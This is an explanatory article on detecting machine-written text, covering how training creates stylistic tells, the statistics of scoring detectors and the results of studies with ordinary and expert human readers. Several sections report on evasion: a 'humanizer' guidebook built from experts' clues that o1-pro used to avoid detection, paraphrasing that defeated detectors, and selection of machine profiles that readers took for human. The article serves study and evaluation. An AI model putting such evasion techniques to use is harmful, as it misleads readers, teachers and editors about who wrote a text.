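# Signs of machine-written text and how quickly they stop working

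## What a sign of machine writing is and how detection is scored

Machine-text detection is the attempt to find out whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write one small piece of text at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution, which gives a probability for each possible next piece. The result is usually fluent and correctly spelled, so teachers, editors and ordinary readers look for subtler signs, such as an overused word or a stock way of building a sentence. Companies also sell detection software, and some makers of language models hide a pattern in the text or keep a record of where it came from.

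All of these methods produce errors, and the signs change as the models change. Comparing the methods requires a little arithmetic and some knowledge of how models acquire their writing patterns.

### How a language model gets its habits

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes the writing as a loop. From the text so far, the model calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. After "She opened the", for instance, "door" might get a probability of 40%, "letter" 10% and "window" 8%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software usually picks at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the same question can get two different answers.

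This loop has no separate step for style, so a model overuses a word when it gives that word somewhat too high a probability in a great many contexts.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the maker runs the model over a huge collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. After this stage, the model can continue a legal contract or a teenager's diary in roughly the style of each, but it is not yet very good at answering questions. Post-training then shapes the model's style through examples and rewards. It starts with fine-tuning, further training on a chosen set of texts, in this case example answers to requests. According to a description quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), OpenAI takes these answers from people or from existing models, so one model's habits can pass to the next. Then people rank competing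 answers, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the maker adjusts the language model until its answers score well.

People's rankings of answers are one source of a model's writing habits. People who compare answers tend to favour wording the model was already likely to produce, even when both answers are equally correct, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Rewarding the model for the answers they prefer makes conventional wording even more common.

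Training on rewards can also turn a very small preference into a large one. In a simplified case, the model can produce only two outputs, identical except for one synonym, and raters prefer the first 55% of the time. The usual training method maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the starting odds between the two outputs by (0.55/0.45) raised to the power 1/β. With even starting odds and β = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, and the model writes the favoured synonym 88% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that this kind of training gives the majority's choice far more than its share.

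Reward models also learn accidental features of their training data. If the preferred answers happen to be longer, or to share some quirk of layout, the reward model may start to give higher scores for the quirk itself, and further training then magnifies it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines this problem. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' frequent use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy personality.

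Post-training doesn't necessarily narrow a model's style. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also describes models whose output was more varied than the human texts they were supposed to match. The habits vary by model. Scientific American describes each model as having its own idiolect, a personal way of using language, which may change from one version to the next.

### A tell is a difference in rates

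A tell is a feature of text that occurs at a different rate in machine writing than in human writing, and that people take as a sign of origin. One example is the present participial clause, as in "He shut the door, leaving his keys inside." *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that post-trained models used these clauses at two to five times the human rate. People also write them every day, so finding one in a text doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote it.

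A feature's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it indicates machine writing. It is the probability of seeing the feature if a machine wrote the text, divided by the probability of seeing it if a person did. If a phrase appears in 30% of machine-written texts and 10% of human ones, its likelihood ratio is 3. The absence of the phrase is weaker evidence, in favor of a human writer, because 70% of machine texts and 90% of human texts lack it, a ratio of about 0.8. A ratio of 1 means the feature gives no information about who wrote the text.

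A sign of machine writing is much more informative in a long text than in a short one, because it has more chances to appear. Suppose people use a feature once per thousand words and a model uses it three times per thousand, with the occurrences scattered independently. A hundred-word product review will probably not contain the feature, whoever wrote it, and finding it at least once is only about 2.7 times as likely if the model wrote the review. A three-thousand-word essay will contain it three times on average if a person wrote it and nine times if the model did. Finding it nine times is almost fifty times as likely if the model wrote the essay.

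Multiplying the ratios of several tells is correct only if the tells are independent given whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and they often aren't. A person with a formal style may use long words, balanced sentences and tidy transitions, and multiplying would count that style three times. Tells can also vary in how useful they are. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which no single feature reliably separated human and machine writing, and the useful features differed between models and collections of text.

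According to Schnell (2026) in *Who Wrote This?*, the words of a text can prove that a machine wrote it only if no person could have written them, i.e. if their probability under human writing is exactly zero. That is implausible for ordinary prose. Where human and machine writing overlap, even an ideal judge with perfect knowledge of both will make some errors. Better software can approach that judge's accuracy but can't exceed it. A high likelihood ratio may still be very good evidence that a machine wrote the text.

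### Scoring a judge of texts

A judge, whether a person or a program, can miss machine-written text or wrongly flag human-written text, so one number is rarely enough to score it. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the judge correctly calls machine-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the judge wrongly calls machine-written. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it can make a poor judge look good. If only 1% of texts are machine-written, a judge that calls every text human is 99% accurate but detects none of the machine-written ones.

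Detection software usually gives each text a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025) explain in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that raising the threshold never increases the false positive rate but may let more machine texts through. The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. A university that might expel a student should set it high, while a website filtering out junk reviews can set it lower.

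AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a way of scoring the software before anyone picks a threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text gets a higher suspicion score than a random human text. Google's *Classification*, a page from a machine-learning course, explains that a value of 1 means every machine text outranks every human one, and 0.5 is guessing. If three machine texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine possible pairs of one machine and one human text. The machine text scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.75, the software catches two of the three machine texts and flags no human text, while with a threshold of 0.35 it catches all three but also flags one human text.

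A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable detector, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce more false alarms than any school or publisher would accept. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose first capping the false positive rate, at 0.5% for example, and then measuring how many machine-written texts the detector still catches.

Scoring detection also requires deciding what counts as machine-written. A writer may ask a model to correct an essay's grammar, or may take an outline from a model and write every sentence. Schnell points out that different rules could reasonably draw the line in different places. An error rate measured under one definition is weak evidence of the error rate under another.

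### What a flag is worth

True and false positive rates measure how often a judge flags texts whose origin is already known. An editor with a flagged manuscript needs to know the probability that a machine wrote it. That probability also depends on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among all the texts being judged.

Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds:

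odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio of the flag

Suppose that 10% of texts are machine-written, and a reader flags 90% of them and 5% of human-written texts. Before a text is flagged, the odds that it is machine-written are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of the flag is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. So two thirds of the flagged texts are machine-written, and one third are written by people.

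Counting texts gives the same result. The table keeps the reader's skill fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Machine texts flagged, per 10,000 texts | Human texts flagged, per 10,000 texts | Chance that a flagged text is machine-written | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |

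At a base rate of 1%, most flags are wrong because there are so many human texts to flag by mistake, but at 50% the same flag is strong evidence. Accuracy hardly changes with the base rate, and it is highest in the row where a flag is the weakest evidence.

When machine texts are rare, cutting false positives improves the reliability of a flag far more than catching more machine texts does. If the reader at the 1% base rate caught every machine text, the chance that a flag is right would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 65%. Even then, the reader would wrongly flag 5,000 of every million human-written essays.

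The share of unflagged texts that are machine-written also depends on the base rate. It is about 1% when the base rate is 10%, and nearly 10% when the base rate is 50%.

An editor has to estimate the base rate from information outside the text, such as a survey or knowledge of the particular writer. Two careful people may start from different estimates and reach different conclusions about the same flag.

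### Four ways to judge origin

The simplest way to detect machine writing is to have a person read the text and decide. This requires no help from the company that made the model, but it is slow and the reader has to know how current models write.

A detector, software that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it, is faster. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way…*, describes two kinds. The first learns from a large collection of texts that people have labelled human or machine. It can work without knowing which model to suspect, but it becomes less accurate as new models appear. The second tests how probable the words are according to a particular language model, since an unusually high probability suggests that the model produced them. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't offer. Still, detectors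 in general can work without the cooperation of the model's maker.

Schnell notes that a detector's score of "98% AI" might be the estimated share of machine-like sentences, or a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage, rather than the probability that a machine wrote the text. If it is meant as a probability, it assumes a base rate, the share of all texts that are machine-written, which may differ from the rate in the classroom where a teacher uses the detector.

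A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a casual reader can't see but someone with the key can test for. The model's maker or operator has to add the pattern while the model is writing, and outsiders can check for it only if the keyholder shares the key or offers a testing service. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency NIST, makes clear that the test has error rates. Failing to find a watermark is weak evidence of a human author, because the text may come from a model that doesn't add one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the use of marking and tracking tools as inconsistent.

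A provenance record is information about a text's origin, separate from the words themselves. It is attached to the text or stored elsewhere, often with a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered the record. A record that a text came from a model exists only if the company running the model or the writing software creates it. NIST also mentions that a company could store everything its model writes and check whether a submitted text closely matches any of it, though researchers have not studied that idea much. A record with a valid signature can still be false or incomplete, because someone can paste machine text into a document and sign it as their own. Human authors can keep notes and dated drafts as evidence of their own writing without any AI company's help, though some of that evidence can also be faked.

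## Online profiles: ordinary readers guess at chance

People read online profiles to decide whom to hire, date or stay with, usually without knowing who or what wrote them. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) tested whether ordinary readers could tell human-written profiles from machine-written ones. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants judged 7,600 profiles. In the three main experiments, they were right 50 to 52% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%.

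### The profile experiments

Each main experiment used profiles from one website: Airbnb (host profiles), OkCupid (dating profiles) or Guru (freelancer profiles). The researchers fine-tuned a language model on tens of thousands of real profiles from the site and had it write new ones. For Airbnb they used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and profiles of 30 to 60 words. For the other two sites they used a version of its successor, GPT-3, and profiles of 60 to 90 words. Each participant read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them machine-written, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". Participants spent a median of about 14 seconds on each profile.

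When guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a profile, readers were right 52.2% of the time for Airbnb profiles, 51.4% for dating profiles and 50.3% for job profiles. Half of the dating group could earn a $3 bonus, on top of a $1.40 payment, by getting at least nine of 12 right, and they scored 51.6%. Half of the job group found out after every answer whether it was correct, and they scored 51.2%. Age and education made little difference. Participants over 50 reached 53%, and those with a university degree did about one percentage point worse than those without.

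Jakesch and colleagues counted a profile as flagged if the reader answered "not sure" or chose either of the two ratings on the AI side. Using the full scale gave similar results. Readers flagged 46% of profiles. Combined with their overall accuracy of 51.7%, this implies that they flagged about 47.9% of machine-written profiles and 44.5% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.08. On a site where 10% of profiles are machine-written, a flag from one of these readers would raise the probability that a profile is machine-written from 10% to 10.7%.

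The test was hard because a 60-word text has little room for telltale signs, and the researchers had trained the models to imitate each site's users. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 also predate the post-training that gave ChatGPT its recognisable style. So the same readers might still notice a chatbot's habits in a long essay.

### Cues that helped and cues that misled

Halfway through, participants explained one of their judgments. About 40% of the explanations referred to content, such as details of family life, 28% to grammar and 24% to tone. Some readers took grammatical errors as a sign of poor software, others as a sign of a fallible person.

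People are often wrong about their own reasons, so Jakesch and colleagues also inferred the cues from readers' judgments. They measured about 180 features of the profiles, mostly with software, and narrowed them to 15. A separate group of 1,300 people labelled profiles as repetitive, nonsensical or grammatically flawed, without being asked who wrote them. The researchers then fitted two statistical models to the same 15 features. One estimated how each feature changed the odds that a reader thought a machine had written the profile, and the other estimated how it changed the odds that a machine had written it.

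An odds ratio above 1 means the odds rise as a profile has more of the feature, and a ratio below 1 means they fall. A cue helps readers if both ratios are on the same side of 1 and misleads them if the ratios are on opposite sides.

| Feature | Odds ratio for suspicion | Odds ratio for machine origin | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | Helped |
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 | Helped |
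| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | Helped |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | Misled |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Misled |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Misled |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Misled |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no clear link) | No information |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (no clear link) | No information |

Repetition was the best available sign of a machine, but readers gave it little weight. Nonsense was also a useful sign. In an example from Jakesch and colleagues' supplement, a GPT-2 host profile praised Vermont for the snow that the family skied on in summer. Rare word pairs were the most misleading cue. They made readers slightly more suspicious, although profiles that contained them had a third lower odds of being machine-written. Readers also trusted profiles that mentioned family or used "I" and "my", which the models had learned to do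 about as often as people.

Among informal features, conversational words were more typical of people, while contractions were more typical of machines. Stanford HAI's news article about the research, *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), lists conversational language among the cues that misled readers, but it was a valid cue according to the paper's own figures.

Jakesch and colleagues built a simple rule that called a profile machine-written if at least one in three labellers had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, and they conclude that participants could have matched it by using only those cues. This may overestimate what participants could have done, since each judged alone while the rule pooled the opinions of two or three people. Still, the profiles contained some usable evidence that readers mostly failed to use.

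### Machine profiles that looked more human than real ones

If readers share mistaken assumptions, a program should be able to exploit them. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which profiles readers would take for human. The predictions were right only about 58% of the time, but that was enough to be useful. The researchers had the same language models write many new profiles, kept the 20% rated most likely to pass as human, and drew 100 of these at random for each site.

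New participants judged these selected profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for real human profiles and 51.6% for ordinary machine-written ones. For selected job profiles, the figure was 71%. One of these job profiles described a mother of three and grandmother of two from Iowa who loved telling stories, but didn't mention a profession.

Selection alone, without any improvement in the language models' writing, made their profiles seem more human than the real ones. This is stronger evidence than the table of odds ratios, because the researchers predicted how people would react to new texts and then tested the prediction on new readers. However, the participants answered before most people had used a chatbot, and today's readers may rely on different cues.

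### Later studies with newer models

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked visitors to their website to read short news fragments and rate on sliders whether a person or a machine had written each one and, separately, whether it was real or fake news. The paper doesn't give the fragments' length. Six models wrote the machine text: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and three smaller models that anyone can download, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral. Over 2,318 judgments, the average ratings of human and machine text didn't differ significantly, and text from all six models scored near the middle of the scale.

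The paper concludes that people can't reliably tell machine-written text from human text, but its design supports this only weakly. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgments were split the same way, only about 46 of them concerned human text, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The reported number of participants is also inconsistent with the number of judgments, since 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments would have made more than 5,000 judgments.

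A later analysis from the same platform, Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), covers 2,438 judgments by 504 people and reports 58.4% accuracy on machine-written text. This is only a true positive rate, so a reader who called every fragment machine-written would have scored 100%. Readers who took more than 34 seconds were right about origin 56.4% of the time, against 47.8% for quicker readers, but the sample contained so little human text that the slower readers may just have been more suspicious. In the same analysis, people who knew more about fake news were more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

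Small samples can also produce large differences between models. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), based on 918 judgments from the platform, GPT-4's text seemed far more human than any other model's. That gap had disappeared in the larger set of 2,318 judgments.

*TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), a study presented in May 2026, is better designed to answer this question. It collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by several language models. About 59% of the 7,943 judgments left after removing low-quality answers were correct. Structured and factual texts were easier to identify than more complex genres, and accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. Readers could tick reasons for their verdicts, but doing so had very little effect on accuracy. Two detectors were right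 88% of the time on the same texts.

These readers did better than chance, but not by enough to be useful on their own. If their errors were about equally common on human and machine texts, a flag from one of them had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. If 10% of texts were machine-written, a flag would raise the probability that a text was machine-written from 10% to about 14%.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026, most of them on text and the rest on images or voices. The texts ranged from restaurant reviews and poems to surgical research papers of about 2,500 words. The review doesn't list the models used in each study, but ChatGPT-4 and GPT-4o appear in titles in its bibliography. Accuracy on text ranged from 28% to 100%, and only two of 24 estimates were clearly above 50%. Twenty experienced surgeons correctly identified the origin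 of the research papers only 54% of the time, even though they read them in full.

The "two of 24" count makes readers look worse than the evidence warrants. Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers in each study and ignored how many texts each person judged. By that method, a study in which readers are 59% accurate needs about 119 readers to count as clearly above chance, and most of the text studies had fewer than 100. Two expert poetry critics both picked out the machine-written poem, but two readers are too few to count as better than chance, whatever they answer. The review's average accuracy for application statements, essays and academic papers, weighted by number of readers, is 58%, very close to the TURING result.

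In one of the two clear successes, 576 Hungarian readers were right 66% of the time about whether a person or a machine had written a short narrative. In the other, 21 women chatted with either a person or a machine. Their accuracy was 85% when the researchers had warned them that their partner might be a machine and 52% when they hadn't. Participants in experiments usually know that some of the texts come from a machine, so an unaided reader who has no reason to wonder about a text's origin may do worse than most experiments suggest.

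The newest model named in these studies is GPT-4o, from 2024. The studies show that untrained readers still did poorly with models newer than GPT-2 and GPT-3, but they don't measure how readers do with the models of late 2026.

### What "at chance" means

Although the profile readers' accuracy was 50%, their answers weren't random. Jakesch and colleagues measured how much the readers agreed with each other and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, where 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. If that figure refers to the two-way verdicts, two readers of the same profile agreed about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This agreement is weak, but over so many judgments it is very unlikely to be luck.

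If readers' agreement (a kappa of 0.07) had come entirely from cues to the profiles' true origin, their accuracy would have been roughly 63%. It was 51.7%, so nearly all of the agreement came from other features, such as whether a profile mentioned family.

For the same reason, asking more people wouldn't help much, since a large group only cancels out errors that its members make independently. If suspicion follows a bell curve across profiles, even the combined verdict of thousands of these readers would be right only about 55% of the time. An editor whose three colleagues all find a text suspicious has learned less than it seems, unless the editor has a separate reason to trust their judgment.

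Readers can even favor the same texts when there is no right answer. For *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces of 200 to 400 words with a chatbot's help, after warning about half of them that a detector would scan the result. Then 251 judges read pairs of these pieces and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, even though almost all of the text in both groups matched the chatbot's output word for word. The study had only 41 pieces, so a few especially likeable ones could account for the difference. Either way, the judges shared an idea of what human writing looks like.

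Shared assumptions can also push accuracy well below 50%. In one study in Ramos's review, 20 university language instructors had a 28% chance of correctly identifying machine translations. If that reflects a consistent error, the instructors could tell machine and human translations apart but mislabeled them. Telling them which label was correct might then have helped them far more than it would help someone who saw no difference. Feedback did not improve the profile readers' accuracy, but *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that it improved detection of GPT-4o's writing.

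Readers can agree because they share an error or because they use valid cues and are often right, so agreement means little until someone has checked their accuracy. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), players of an online game tried to find the sentence where a machine took over from a human writer. They found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The best tenth of the players agreed with one another much more than the profile readers did, scoring 0.40 on a similar scale.

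A few people can also be good at the task even when the average is near chance. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators three Italian short stories, two by GPT-4o and one by a person. The average result was inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators told the machine-written stories from the human one, more than luck would explain. Three stories are too few to show whether any particular translator could do it again. Experience with the models seems to matter. People who often use ChatGPT for writing detect its text accurately, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025).

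## News and magazine articles: practised readers do far better

People who regularly write and edit with language models can do far better than the profile readers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had five such people judge 300 English articles, half of them machine-written. The majority vote was right about 299.

### The article experiment

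The human articles came from eight American publications, including the New York Times, National Geographic and Scientific American. For each article, the researchers gave a language model the title, subtitle, approximate length and place of publication, and had it write its own version. Average lengths ranged from about 625 to 815 words.

Readers saw one article at a time, in random order and without its title, and didn't know that the articles came in pairs. They labelled each one human or machine, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the clues they had used and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They spent roughly five to seven and a half minutes on each article, while the profile readers had spent about 14 seconds on each profile.

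The articles were divided into five sets of 60. Nine people judged the first set, half of which GPT-4o had written. Four of them either never used language models or didn't use them for writing. These four had a true positive rate of 56.7% and a false positive rate of 51.7%, so a flag from one of them had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, as it did for the profile readers. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The other five used language models for writing every day or every week, and most worked as editors, proofreaders or writers. Their true positive rate was 92.7% and their false positive rate was between 3% and 4%, which gives a likelihood ratio of more than 20.

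This comparison probably overstates what experience alone can do, because Russell and colleagues selected their experts for accuracy. Only one expert came from the original group. To find more, the researchers recruited ten people with similar experience and tested them on five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five candidates got at least four right, and four of them then scored at least 90% on the full first set. So six of the ten candidates didn't qualify, although some might have done well on easier articles. The other four sets are a fairer test of the experts than the first, because the researchers didn't use them for selection.

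### Paraphrased and humanized articles

The later sets used different models and included two attempts to disguise the machine-written text. The majority vote never flagged a human-written article, so the table gives only its true positive rate.

| Machine text | True positive rate, majority vote | True positive rates, individual experts | False positive rates, individual experts |
|---|---|---|---|
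| GPT-4o | 100% | 86.7–96.7% | 0–6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% | 0–30% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 86.7–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 16.7–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro, humanized | 100% | 0–100% | 0–23.3% |

In the second set, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one expert wrongly labelled nine of the 30 human articles as machine-written. This expert relied heavily on spotting overused words and had never used Claude, which overuses different words from ChatGPT. Three other experts hadn't used Claude either, but they identified nearly all of its articles.

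For the third set, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence, which did not help them pass as human. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations, up from 69.8% for ordinary GPT-4o articles, perhaps because the model added more of its characteristic words as it reworded each sentence. Some detectors did much worse on the paraphrased text. Fast-DetectGPT, a free program that examines word probabilities, caught every ordinary GPT-4o article but only 56.7% of the paraphrased ones.

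OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, during the experiments, and the researchers used its o1-pro version for the last two sets. One expert, a copyeditor who had caught 93.3% of the paraphrased articles, caught only 16.7% of o1-pro's. The copyeditor took contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used them often. The profile readers had made a similar mistake about contractions.

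The fifth set tested a humanizer. Russell and colleagues paid the experts for lists of the clues they used, combined the lists into a guidebook, and had o1-pro write articles that avoided the machine habits it described. The copyeditor caught none of these articles, and another expert wrongly flagged 23.3% of the human-written ones. The experts gave the lowest possible confidence rating in 15.1% of their verdicts on this set, but their majority vote still made no errors.

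The vote worked because the experts made different mistakes. One noticed that machine-written articles often quoted people named Emily or Sarah, names that appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another focused on whether quotations sounded natural, and a third on the article's flow and detail. If the other four experts had made independent errors on the humanized set, a panel that included the copyeditor would have missed about one machine-written article in 37. A vote among profile readers would have helped little because they shared the same mistaken assumptions.

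A single expert is much less reliable than the panel. Over all 300 articles, individual true positive rates ranged from 59.3% to 97.3%, and false positive rates from 1.3% to 12%. The panel flagged none of the 150 human articles, but its false positive rate may still be above zero. A panel with a 2% rate would have about a one in twenty chance of getting the same result. With a 2% false positive rate, if 10% of the articles an editor received were machine-written, about 85% of the panel's flags would be correct.

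Only one detector, from the company Pangram, came close to the panel. The version trained on humanized text also caught 99.3% of the machine-written articles, but it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 85.3% overall but fewer than half of the humanized articles.

### What the experts looked for

The experts wrote 1,500 explanations, which GPT-4o sorted into categories that the researchers had worked out by hand. The table shows the most common categories. The shares include explanations for both right and wrong verdicts, and many explanations mention several clues.

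| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts associated with machine writing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Certain words and phrases used too often |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Predictable patterns, such as always listing three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Almost no errors |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, unsurprising writing with little humour |
| Quotes | 22.3% | Formal speakers who sound like the rest of the article |
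| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

The inexperienced readers also paid attention to vocabulary, but they suspected any rare or fancy word, while the experts knew which words the models overused. Inexperienced readers expected people to use more correct grammar than machines, but the experts knew that people make more errors. The inexperienced readers also tended to attribute any neutral tone to a machine, although neutral tone is common in news articles.

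Vocabulary was also the easiest clue to hide. The experts mentioned it in 57.1% of their correct explanations for ordinary o1-pro articles, but in only 42.3% for the humanized ones, which o1-pro had written with instructions to avoid the listed words. The vote was just as accurate because other clues remained. For example, the humanized articles gave people titles such as "Dr." or "Prof." much more often than human journalists do. With o1-pro, the experts also looked more for signs of a human writer, such as repeating the plain verb "says" where the model would vary it with "notes" or "explains".

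Vocabulary could also mislead the experts. When they wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word such as "crucial". The panel missed only one machine-written article. Three experts had concentrated on its vocabulary and sentence structure, and found too little there to make them suspicious.

GPT-4o did worse than the experts even with the guidebook. Russell and colleagues gave it the guidebook and asked it to judge the same articles and explain its verdicts. It caught 78% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the human ones. It caught one of the 30 humanized articles.

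### Researchers reading nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 practised readers, who were researchers and students working with language models. Each judged texts in their native language. The study covered nine languages and 16 datasets, ranging from news and student essays to tweets, with machine text from 11 models, including GPT-4o. The readers' average accuracy was 87.6%, or about 85% when the results are weighted by the number of examples.

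Accuracy varied widely between datasets. It was close to 100% for English peer reviews, Russian news and answers from the Chinese question site Zhihu, but 80% for Russian academic summaries, 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% for Arabic tweets. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data includes so much of it. Most datasets had only one judge, so a low score could also reflect that person's weaknesses.

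The annotators noticed many of the same differences as the experts who judged the English articles. Human texts had more specific names, numbers and places, and varied more in length, structure and emotion. Machine texts often lacked regional, cultural or religious detail, and sometimes mixed in words from another language.

The researchers then had the annotators write new instructions meant to remove these differences. When the same people judged the new machine texts, their accuracy fell to 72.5%. The five experts' average accuracy also fell in the English study, from about 95% on the first set of articles to 83% on the humanized set. Most of that fall came from the copyeditor, whom the others could outvote, so the panel still caught every humanized article. Wang and colleagues' annotators mostly worked alone, so their errors usually could not be outvoted.

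Wang and colleagues also asked ten annotators which text they liked best: the human text, the original machine text, the machine text written with the improved instructions, or none of these. They chose the human text only about half the time. Those who could easily recognise the human text usually preferred it, but in the datasets where annotators struggled to recognise it, they chose a machine text at least two thirds of the time. The paper interprets this as a tendency to favour machine text when its origin is unclear. But two of the three texts came from a model, so a reader with no preference would also pick a machine text two thirds of the time.

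Annotators may have preferred the human text they recognised out of loyalty to human authors, or because of the same differences in quality that made it recognisable. The experiment can't separate the two. Even when they recognised human text, they didn't always prefer it. For emotional questions from Zhihu, three of four annotators preferred the machine answers, partly because some of the human answers were mean-spirited.

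### Learning from feedback

Ordinary readers can improve within a single session if they get feedback on each answer. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 Czech readers pairs of passages of about 100 words each. One passage in each pair was the real continuation of an existing Czech text, and the other was a continuation written by GPT-4o. Each reader judged 17 scored pairs. Those who learned the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who received no feedback until the end.

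The 65.1% includes answers the readers gave before they had learned much. In the researchers' statistical model, the feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair and more than doubled over the session. The group without feedback showed no clear improvement. Practice without feedback seems to help little in general. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect of only 0.1 to 0.2% in the study of ten genres described earlier.

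Readers found the human passage easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. That assumption led to many errors, and the group that received feedback relied on it less.

Feedback also made readers' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but readers without feedback did worst when they gave the highest confidence rating, and those answers were right less than half the time. Readers with feedback did much better when they felt certain. Teachers who have never checked such judgments against known answers therefore shouldn't treat their own certainty as evidence against a student.

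Milička and colleagues found no significant link between how often people used language models and how accurate they were. This seems to conflict with the article experiment, but the question about use didn't distinguish writing with a model from other uses. One of the four inexperienced article readers also used chatbots daily, but not for writing. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the most frequent users had twice the odds of a correct answer as non-users. Another possible explanation is that people who edit machine text get a kind of feedback, because they know where the text came from while they work on it.

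### Why accuracy can be near chance or near perfect

Readers seem to do best when they are experienced and the text is long. The four inexperienced readers saw the same long articles as the experts and were right only about half the time. A person with research experience in machine text judged the Arabic tweets and was also right about half the time. A short text may not contain enough of the signs that an expert knows. The tweet result is weaker evidence because it comes from one person reading several dialects.

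Experience with language models is what helps, and knowing the subject doesn't seem to be enough. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 63 university lecturers judged excerpts resembling student theses and correctly identified 57% of the machine-written texts and 64% of the human ones. The surgeons who judged research papers in their own field also had expert knowledge and plenty of text to go on, but they did little better than chance.

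Showing texts in pairs makes the task easier. A reader who knows that exactly one of two texts is human only has to decide which seems more human, and accuracy on such pairs is equivalent to the AUROC of the reader's suspicions. If suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for human and machine texts, then

accuracy on single texts = Φ(Φ⁻¹(accuracy on pairs) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This assumes that half the texts are machine-written and that the reader sets the best threshold. Under these assumptions, 88% on pairs corresponds to about 80% on single texts. The Czech readers' 65.1% corresponds to about 61%, and the 55.4% without feedback to about 54%, which is close to the results for online profiles.

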